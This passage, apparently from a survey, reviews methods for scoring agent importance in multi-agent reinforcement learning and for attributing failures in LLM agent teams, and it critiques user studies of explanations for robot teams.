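Even a pruned decision tree lists actions for many situations. A much smaller summary gives each agent a single number, its contribution to the team's reward, so a team of twenty needs only twenty numbers. These scores don't describe what the agents do, but researchers can use them to find which agents matter. Similarly, researchers studying teams of language models look for the agent and the step that made a particular run fail.

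### The Shapley value

The best-known score is the Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in game theory in 1953 as a fair way to split what a group earns. If the agents join the team one at a time, each can be credited with the increase in reward when it joins. An agent's Shapley value is its average credit over all possible joining orders.

The three rescue robots earn one point for each completed task. A robot alone earns nothing, since it cannot get past the obstacle to the fire. The aerial robot and either ground robot together earn 1 point, for the rescue. The two ground robots together earn 2, for the obstacle and the fire, and all three robots together earn 3.

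| Order of joining | Aerial | Ground 1 | Ground 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aerial, ground 1, ground 2 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Aerial, ground 2, ground 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Ground 1, aerial, ground 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Ground 1, ground 2, aerial | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Ground 2, aerial, ground 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Ground 2, ground 1, aerial | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| **Average** | **0.67** | **1.17** | **1.17** |

The agents' values always add up to the reward of the full team, which is 3 here. Agents that contribute equally to every group get equal values, and an agent that never changes the reward gets 0.

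A group of agents is called a coalition. If v(S) is the reward that coalition S earns, the Shapley value of agent i is

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! · (N − |S| − 1)! / N!] · [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)],

where the sum runs over all coalitions S that do not include i. The first bracket is the share of orders in which exactly the members of S join before i.

Each agent is either in a coalition or not, so N agents have 2^N possible coalitions. Three agents have eight, and twenty have 1,048,576. If rewards depend on chance, each coalition must be run many times. At 1,000 runs per coalition, twenty agents require more than a billion runs.

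So the number of coalitions also grows exponentially, but more slowly than the table of feature combinations. A fourth rescue robot doubles the number of coalitions but multiplies the size of the table by 64. Extra state variables don't add coalitions.

### Sampling the coalitions

Heuillet, Couthouis and Díaz-Rodríguez (2021), in *Collective eXplainable AI*, avoid the full calculation by sampling. For each agent, they draw M random coalitions, run each one with and without the agent, and average the differences. That takes 2M runs per agent, or 2MN for N agents. By their own count, then, the amount of computation grows linearly with the number of agents, although they write that it does not grow. With M = 1,000, the calculation for five agents took about ten hours on an ordinary processor.

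The random draw has to follow Shapley's weights. If every coalition is equally likely, the average is the Banzhaf value, a different measure. For the rescue robots, the Banzhaf values are 0.75, 1.25 and 1.25, which add up to 3.25 instead of 3.

A program also needs a way to remove an agent from a team that trained with it. Heuillet and colleagues tried three substitutes: the agent does nothing, acts at random, or copies the actions of a random teammate. In Harvest, a game in which agents pick apples without stripping the trees bare, the scores from idle agents differed from those from copied actions by 73 points on average, compared with about 450 points earned by the whole team. An agent's score therefore depends partly on the substitute used. The researchers prefer idle agents because the other two substitutes do damage of their own, such as killing trees.

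The researchers first tested the method on three predators that chase one prey. Even when the predators were equally fast, some caught the prey more often than others, and the Shapley values ranked them in order of catches. When their speeds differed, faster predators ranked higher. In the first experiment, the sampled values were within 5 percent of the exact ones on average. In the second, they were within 8 percent, except for the slowest predator, whose value was close to zero. This is a good check of the sampling, but counting catches would have produced the same rankings. The Shapley value would be more useful where it disagrees with the catch count, for example if one predator drives the prey towards another.

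In Harvest, five of the six agents had nearly equal Shapley values and the sixth had a value near zero. The sixth agent was wandering about without picking any apples, which the researchers had not known before. They confirmed that it contributed little by removing it in a separate experiment, where the team's reward stayed the same. They also acknowledge that Shapley values cannot explain a single run or a single action, because they are averages over many runs.

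### One idle agent at a time

Mahjoub, de Kock and colleagues (2023), in *Efficiently Quantifying Individual Agent Importance in Cooperative MARL*, use less computation than Shapley values require by removing only one agent at a time from the full team. At every step, they copy the environment once for each agent. In each copy, that agent does nothing while the others act as planned. The agent's importance is the average difference between the team's actual reward and the reward in that copy. With twenty agents, this takes twenty copies per step, while computing the exact Shapley values for a single step took about two hours.

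In tests with four foragers and four warehouse robots, the score that takes less computation correlated strongly with the Shapley value and with each agent's own reward, which the agents never saw. The Shapley value ranked the agents somewhat more reliably. Mahjoub and colleagues also used their score to investigate why, in earlier work, one training method unexpectedly beat a supposedly better one at foraging. They found that agents trained with the winning method contributed more equally. That is a plausible explanation, but the comparison of importance scores comes from a single training run of each method.

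The score counts only the immediate reward, so a robot that removes the obstacle gets no credit for the fire a teammate puts out ten steps later. The scores also may not add up to what the team earned. Suppose the aerial robot and the first ground robot rescue the victim, both ground robots remove the obstacle, and the second ground robot puts out the fire. Over the run, the aerial robot scores 1 and each ground robot scores 2, for a total of 5, although the team earned 3.

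### Equal scores for different teams

Two robots are enough to show what a score can hide. Each of the teams below earns 2 points when both robots work:

| Team | Reward of one robot alone | Shapley value of each | Loss if one robot stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both are needed | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Each does its own job | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Either can do everything | 2 | 1 | 0 |

The Shapley values are identical, yet if one robot breaks down, the first team loses its entire reward and the third team loses none. The score that takes less computation measures this loss, shown in the last column, so it distinguishes the teams. But it is zero for both robots in the third team, and an engineer who removed both as useless would lose the entire reward.

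Interaction among more than two agents is just as easy to miss. The robots at the circular workbench are interchangeable, so their Shapley values are equal whether or not the team deadlocks.

### Learning whom to ignore

An agent may be vital at one moment and irrelevant at the next. Chen, Wang and colleagues, in *Understanding Individual Agent Importance in Multi-Agent System via Counterfactual Reasoning*, presented at the AAAI conference in 2025, therefore score every agent at every step. Their method, EMAI, works as follows:

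1. Run the trained team 500 times to estimate its normal reward.
2. Give each agent a "masking agent", which receives the same observation and decides whether to replace the agent's action with a random one.
3. Train the masking agents together to keep the reward close to normal, with a small bonus for every action they replace.
4. Treat an agent as important at a given step if its masking agent is unlikely to replace its action.

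The masking agents have 2^N joint choices at each step, so EMAI uses centralized training for decentralized execution. Together, the masking agents form a second joint policy, which is no easier to read than the one it is meant to explain.

To test the scores, the researchers randomized the actions of the agent that a method ranked highest at each step and measured how much the reward changed. They divided that change by the change from randomizing an agent picked at random, so a value of 1 means the method did no better than a random pick. The three baselines were a method for finding critical moments in single-agent policies, the values an agent learns in training, and the gradients of its action probabilities.

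| Task | Best baseline | EMAI |
|---|---|---|
| StarCraft, mixed units | 2.87 | 4.34 |
| StarCraft, 27 against 30 | 1.12 | 1.60 |
| StarCraft, 8 units | 1.49 | 1.86 |
| Football, counterattack | 1.20 | 1.34 |
| Football, three against one | 1.10 | 1.22 |
| Navigation, spreading out | 2.39 | 2.83 |
| Navigation with messages | 2.86 | 3.63 |

EMAI beat the best baseline in every task by 11 to 51 percent. With 27 units, two baselines did worse than a random pick. But EMAI's training and the test use nearly the same operation, replacing actions and observing the reward, so EMAI has an advantage over methods built for other purposes.

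Two further experiments are more independent of the training. The first added noise to the observations of EMAI's top-ranked agent, which reduced the reward by 1.41 in the battle of 27 against 30, compared with 0.48 for the best baseline. The second replaced the top-ranked agent's actions with ones recorded in successful games, which raised the reward by 1.44 in the football counterattack, compared with 0.07 for the best baseline. So EMAI finds good agents to target, whether the aim is to attack the team or repair it. In a survey of 36 people, 75 percent found EMAI's choices closer to their intuition, but this measures opinion of the explanations and does not test them.

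EMAI can also mislead when agents are interchangeable. If either of two identical robots can do the whole task by itself, the masking agents do best by replacing one robot's actions and leaving the other's unchanged, so the two robots can get opposite scores.

### Teams that write to each other

In a team of language-model agents, each agent has its own role, such as planning, programming or searching the web. The agents send each other text, and some of that text triggers actions such as running a program. Each agent's input usually includes the conversation so far, so the joint state grows with every message. If a model has a vocabulary of 50,000 word fragments, a message of 100 fragments has about 10^470 possible versions. A policy table for such a team would be too long to write out, but a person can read the log of one run.

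*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduces *Who&When*, a dataset of 184 logs of failed runs from 127 multi-agent systems. In each log, human annotators marked the decisive error, which is the earliest step at which a correct action, with everything before it unchanged, would have turned the failure into a success. The annotators were uncertain about 15 to 30 percent of their labels, and they did not always agree.

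Zhang and colleagues then asked language models to find the same errors. The best method named the right agent in 53.5 percent of the logs but the right step in only 14.2 percent, and accuracy fell as the logs got longer. Naming the agent is easier because an agent may speak many times and a guess at any of its steps counts as correct, as *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) points out.

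People agree well on shorter logs. For *TRAJDEBUG* (2026), three annotators each labelled 486 failed runs. Their agreement, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.91 for runs that averaged 29 steps and 0.67 for programming tasks that averaged 120 steps. The tasks also differ in kind, so length may not fully explain the gap. In about 8 percent of the programming runs, no two annotators chose the same step.

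### The best results of 2026

Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ReCast*, had a language model read each log and trained a small network to find the faulty step from that model's internal activity. (The activity is the reader's, not that of the agents that failed.) The table gives the percentage of logs in which each method picked exactly the right step:

| Failed runs | Random step | GPT-5.6 Luna, step by step | ReCast |
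|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When, automatically built teams | 16.4 | 32.0 | 45.4 |
| Who&When, hand-built teams | 5.8 | 19.0 | 33.3 |
| TraceElephant, Captain-Agent | 12.6 | 29.4 | 35.7 |
| TraceElephant, Magentic-One | 5.9 | 15.9 | 27.0 |
| AFTraj-2K | 11.5 | 54.4 | 84.1 |
| Who&When Pro | 25.7 | 63.6 | 91.4 |

*Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026) introduced TraceElephant, which also records each agent's full input. On the logs from hand-built teams, ReCast leads the best earlier method by nine percentage points, but there are only 58 of these logs, so the difference is about five logs.

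In *DeFA* (2026), three language models that went through the Who&When logs step by step found the exact step in 22 to 27 percent of cases and came within three steps in about 60 percent. Getting that close would help a developer with a long log, but many of these logs are so short that a seven-step window can cover most of the log.

Most of the errors behind the last two rows of the table are artificial, so the high scores there do not show that the problem is solved. In Who&When Pro, an agent was instructed to make a mistake at a chosen step, and 108 of the 163 test failures in AFTraj-2K arose in a similar way. For each dataset, ReCast was also trained on other logs from the same collection. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (Xu and Gao, 2026) shows that such errors can be recognizable from their wording alone. Its simple word-counting classifier reads one step at a time, so it cannot check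 a step against earlier ones. It still found the planted error in all 311 logs of one system in Who&When Pro and in 95 percent of the 3,276 logs of another.

In the first of these systems, the agent's written reasoning almost always stopped right after the planted error. Xu and Gao trained two language models on these logs, and both found the error at least 99.7 percent of the time. When they filled the later steps with plausible reasoning, the trained models' accuracy fell by 31 to 99 percentage points, while that of language models without this training fell by at most nine points.

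The audit did not include ReCast, so nobody knows how much of its 91.4 percent depends on similar clues. AFTraj-2K gives some reason to doubt that score. A classifier that, like ReCast, used a language model's internal activity found 78 percent of the planted errors but only 31 percent of those agents made on their own. GPT-4.1 found 48 percent of the planted errors and 55 percent of the agents' own. The first four rows of the table are therefore a better guide to ordinary failures, and in those rows, even the best method picks the wrong step more often than the right one.

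Labels based on planted errors are also uncertain. *Conformal Agent Error Attribution* (2026) treats the planted step as the decisive error whenever the run fails, although some of those runs might have failed without it.

The choice of score also affects how much better a model looks than a method that blames every agent. In Aegis, a dataset in which several agents can be at fault, blaming every agent scored 49.2 percent on a measure that gives partial credit, and GPT-4.1 scored 50.0 percent. But GPT-4.1 named exactly the right agents in 20.7 percent of the conversations, compared with 1.5 percent for blaming every agent.

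### One culprit or several

The definition of a decisive error has the same trouble with dependence as the scores for robots. Suppose a programmer agent introduces a bug and a reviewer agent approves it. Correcting either step would save the run, so the decisive error is the programmer's, because it came first. The label leaves out the reviewer, who might let through any other bug as well. If the programmer instead introduces two separate bugs, each enough to ruin the result, correcting only one does not save the run, so there may be no decisive error.

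Some researchers no longer try to trace a failure to a single cause. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) combines the judgements of several annotators, who may each identify different steps. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) sorts failures by type and allows several labels for one failure, because causes often interact.

A rerun may also succeed by luck, because language-model agents can act differently each time. Suppose a team succeeds in 40 percent of reruns, whichever step they start from. If a developer makes a useless correction at each of ten steps and reruns the team once from each, the probability that at least one rerun succeeds is 1 − 0.6^10, or 99.4 percent. The developer would almost certainly find a "decisive error" that had nothing to do with the failure. To avoid this, they would need to rerun the team many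 times from each step, with and without the correction, and compare the success rates.

### What the messages add

A log of messages can contain a cause that nobody thought to look for, unlike a recording of robots, which contains only the features somebody chose to record. In one of Xu and Gao's examples, an agent says a book is ready to be put away, although the log of an earlier step shows that the book was not there. A reader can find this contradiction without a list of features or access to the model's weights.

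Xu and Gao also measured how much the agents' written reasoning helps. Three language models found the planted error in 56 to 59 percent of the logs when the reasoning was included, and their accuracy dropped by 42 to 46 points without it. Part of that drop may come from traces left in the text when the error was planted, so the benefit for natural errors could be smaller. The written reasons may also differ from what produced the agent's choice.

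Even a clear log covers only one path through the team's possible conversations. It shows that the reviewer missed this bug, but not how often the reviewer misses bugs or what it would have done if the programmer had described the code differently. A collection of failed runs doesn't show how often the reviewer misses bugs either, because it leaves out the runs in which the programmer made the same mistake and the reviewer caught it. Logs of both successful and failed runs would give an estimate of how often the team fails, with the usual limits of test runs.

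## Tests of what people understand from the explanations

Boggess and colleagues have run four experiments to test whether charts, answers and diagrams help people understand a team. In each one, people answered more questions correctly with the new method than with the alternative. But most of the answers could be worked out from the explanation, so the scores are much better evidence of how well people use an explanation than of how well they understand the team.

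### Charts, animations and filtered answers

For the 2022 study, Boggess and colleagues recruited 116 people through university mailing lists. The study had a within-subject design, meaning every participant used both methods, so neither could look better because unusually able people had been assigned to it. The researchers also randomly varied which questions went with which method, so that easy questions would not favour either one.

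One part of the study compared the charts with animations of the same most probable path. Participants answered two questions with each, such as which robots are required to remove an obstacle. On average, they got 1.8 of 2 right with charts and 0.9 with animations.

The other part compared answers to "when", "why not" and "what" queries with and without the relevancy filter. Participants answered six questions with each version and on average got 5.2 right with the filtered answers and 2.3 with the unfiltered.

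Participants may have learned nothing from the unfiltered answers. In the published examples, the "when" and "why not" questions offer "yes" and "no", and the "what" question offers five actions and "I don't know". If all the questions had these formats, someone guessing would score 4 × 1/2 + 2 × 1/5 = 2.4 out of 6 on average.

### Plans and teams without a shared clock

In the 2023 study by Boggess and colleagues, 88 participants saw a plan the robots could carry out (Plan A), one they could not (Plan B), and an explanation of why Plan B fails. Participants then decided whether a new Plan C was feasible. They averaged 3.1 correct answers out of 4 with the researchers' explanations, compared with 0.6 with the baseline explanations.

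The baseline result is far worse than guessing, since answering "yes" or "no" at random would get 2 of 4 on average. Participants could also answer "not sure", and many probably did. The baseline reports only the first failure in a plan. In the published example, Plan C fails because robot 1 needs robot 3's help to rescue the victim. The baseline leaves this out, and Boggess and colleagues acknowledge that nobody could answer the question about Plan C correctly without it. The large gap therefore mostly confirms that people need the missing fact.

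For decentralized teams, Boggess and colleagues ran two smaller studies. In the first, 20 people answered an average of 4.25 of 6 questions correctly with the new summaries and 3.1 with separate graphs for each agent. The summaries covered the three most frequent plans in 100 runs. Participants saw a table of who does which task and a list of ordering rules derived from each Hasse diagram, so the result is evidence for the table and list but not for the diagrams, which remain untested.

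In the second study, 21 people did better with the new explanations on all three types of query. The paper shows these scores only in a chart, but the differences are large compared with the variation between participants. The baseline again lacked information that the questions required. For example, one question asks for every task that could follow robot 2's check of the stairs. The new explanation lists two tasks that will follow and one that may, while the baseline lists only tasks described as certain.

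### Ratings of the explanations

After using each method, participants rated it from 1 to 5 on seven qualities: understanding, satisfaction, detail, completeness, usefulness for answering the questions, and how well it showed that the robots were reliable and trustworthy.

| Comparison | Qualities on which the new method scored significantly higher |
|---|---|
| Charts and animations | Completeness |
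| Filtered and unfiltered answers | All seven |
| Explanations of infeasible plans | Understanding, satisfaction, detail, usefulness |
| Summaries of decentralized teams | Completeness |
| Answers about decentralized teams | All seven |

Participants got half as many answers right with animations as with charts, yet on average they rated the animations slightly higher for understanding, reliability and trust. These differences in ratings were not significant. Boggess and colleagues suggest that people like watching the robots move and seeing the effects of each task.

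People are also poor judges of what an explanation leaves out. In the 2023 study, the baseline explanations omitted failures, but participants did not rate them as significantly less complete. Boggess and colleagues point out that the participants did not know how many failures there were. An inspector who reads a summary of a trained team does not know how many failures the team had either.

In the study of decentralized summaries, participants learned their scores before they rated the methods, so some ratings may reflect how well they had done.

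*Natural Language Specification of Reinforcement Learning Policies through Differentiable Decision Trees* (2021) reports a similar split between preference and performance for a single agent. Its 231 participants predicted the agent's actions more accurately from a decision tree than from text, but preferred to use the text. In *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Gyevnar and Towers argue that ratings measure only users' opinions, and call for tests of what people can do with an explanation, such as finding a fault in an agent. By that standard, the question scores matter more than the ratings, though none of the four studies tested whether people could find a fault.

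### Treating answers as people

The 2022 paper reports using paired t-tests. A paired t-test averages the differences between each participant's two scores and divides that average by its standard error, which is the standard deviation of the differences divided by the square root of the number of participants. With 116 participants, the test has 115 degrees of freedom, but the paper reports 462 for the charts and 1,390 for the query answers.

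Those numbers fit a different test, one that compares two groups of independent answers. The participants gave 116 × 2 × 2 = 464 answers about summaries and 116 × 6 × 2 = 1,392 answers about queries, and this test subtracts 2 from each total. The reported t value for the queries, 21.1, also fits, because treating every answer as a separate observation gives about 21.5.

This matters because answers from the same person tend to be correlated. Someone who misunderstands the charts will probably get both chart questions wrong. In the extreme case, where each participant gets all six questions right or all six wrong, the last five answers add no information. A test that treats the six answers as coming from six people would still multiply t by √6, or about 2.4, and could make a chance difference look significant.

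The error does not change the conclusion here. The difference between a participant's two scores on the summary questions must lie between −2 and 2. With an average of 0.9, the standard deviation is at most about 1.8, so a proper paired test would give a t value of at least 5.4. The same reasoning gives at least 5.9 for the queries. Any value above 2 would be significant at the 5 percent level. The later studies report the right degrees of freedom for paired tests (87, 19 and 20).

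### What the questions measure

Many of the questions start with "Based on the explanation". In one explanation from the 2022 study, robot 3 rescues the victim when it and either of the other robots detect the victim. The participant then looks at a map and decides whether robot 3 performs the rescue. This tests whether people can apply a rule to a picture, which is reasonable to test because they failed to do so with the unfiltered answers. But if the rule is wrong about the policy, a participant can give the expected answer and still be wrong about what the team does.

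The question about which robots are "required" to remove the obstacle has a similar problem. A chart of one path shows only which robots removed it on that path, and another pair might also have been able to remove it. Participants who gave the expected answer may have learned something the chart does not support.

The choice of baselines also favours the new methods. Boggess and colleagues adapted most of the baselines from single-agent methods, which were not designed to show cooperation, and then asked participants about cooperation. They had little choice, because few methods for teams existed, but the studies therefore do not compare the explanations with a strong alternative. No participants tried to answer the questions from a policy table or network weights, so the studies also do not measure how much better the explanations are than direct inspection.

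The participants were mostly young adults from university mailing lists, and none of the studies recruited professional operators or safety inspectors. The tasks were small. The 2022 study used grids of three by six and six by six cells, and the study of decentralized queries used four robots and four tasks. The computational experiments went up to nineteen agents, but no study measured how people's scores change as a team grows.

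### How large a model people can follow

Other researchers have varied the size of a model, but only with single models, not teams. In *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (Lage, Chen and colleagues, 2019), people used lists of rules to predict which meals or medicines would suit imaginary aliens, about whom nobody has prior knowledge. In the experiment on length, the lists had two, five or ten lines. Each extra line added about one second to the response time, and each newly defined concept added about six seconds.

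Participants were also slower when a concept had its own name and definition than when its conditions were written out wherever they were needed. So inventing features to shorten a policy can make it slower to use if readers have to keep looking up what the features mean.

Neither length nor new concepts had a significant effect on accuracy. However, Lage and colleagues excluded everyone who failed the practice questions, and only 367 of the 900 people they recruited remained in the analysis. The result applies to people who could already do the task, with lists of at most ten lines, while Koller and Parr's decision list for twenty machines has 78 lines.

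In *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019) had 930 people work out a model's yes-or-no output by hand, then judge what it would be after a small change to the input. Someone guessing would get each answer right half the time and both right a quarter of the time.

| Model | Original input | Changed input | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 77% | 77% | 64% |
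| Logistic regression | 64% | 62% | 46% |
| Neural network | 60% | 54% | 36% |

The networks had only three hidden units, and some people still needed more than half an hour. On the changed input, they did no better than chance. This is strong evidence that people cannot usefully read network weights by hand.

For trees, accuracy fell as the number of operations rose. A path through five levels took 17 operations and one through ten levels took 32, or three per level plus two. By this count, a path through one of Farooq and Iqbal's 15-level drone trees takes up to 47 operations, and finding the joint action of all five drones takes up to 235. Slack and colleagues suggest that people may struggle above about 100 operations. But all the models above that level in their study were networks, so the difficulty could come from the type of model.

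In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018), people predicted what a model would say an apartment was worth. The model used either two features or eight, and participants either saw its formula or did not. All four versions gave the same predictions for the apartments used in the comparison. People predicted the model best when they saw the formula with two features. They did worst when they saw the one with eight, even worse than people who saw no formula at all and had only watched the model price ten other apartments. Eight numbers were apparently enough to make reading the model less useful than watching it. (Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues also allowed for each person's general tendency to guess high or low, which avoids the mistake of treating answers as people.)

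Newer work on reinforcement learning adds little to this. *ReShap* had 50 people trace a decision tree for the game Ms. Pac-Man, but it reports their accuracy only in charts. The questions also do not match the printed tree, because they give values only for features 2, 4 and 12, and the tree's first test uses feature 13. Other researchers measure readability without people. *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs* (2025) uses a policy's running time and memory as substitutes. *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* counts a tree's leaves and acknowledges that controlled user studies are still necessary.

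### States that the explanation left out

None of the four studies by Boggess and colleagues tests whether people can predict what a team will do in states that the explanation omitted. Plan C in the 2023 study comes closest, because participants had to judge a plan they had not seen. In the published example, however, the explanation includes the rule that decides the answer. The "why not" questions use a second map, but the explanation again gives the condition to look for.

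A proper test would set aside some joint states before building the explanation, run the team from those states, and compare its actions with what people predict. It would also give credit for "I can't tell" when the explanation does not contain the answer. For example, participants might see a summary of a thousand successful runs at the circular workbench, then be asked what happens when every robot gets a job at once. The summary does not cover that case, and someone who confidently predicts another success is wrong about the team despite having understood the summary.

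The apartment study offers some evidence on unusual cases, although it involved only one model. The formula added $350,000 for every bathroom, so it greatly overvalued an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. People who could see the formula corrected this mistake less than people who could not. The difference largely disappeared when a message pointed out the apartment's odd layout, which suggests that the details of the formula had distracted people from it. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues could write that message because they had chosen the apartment, whereas someone inspecting a trained team would first have to find the unusual state.
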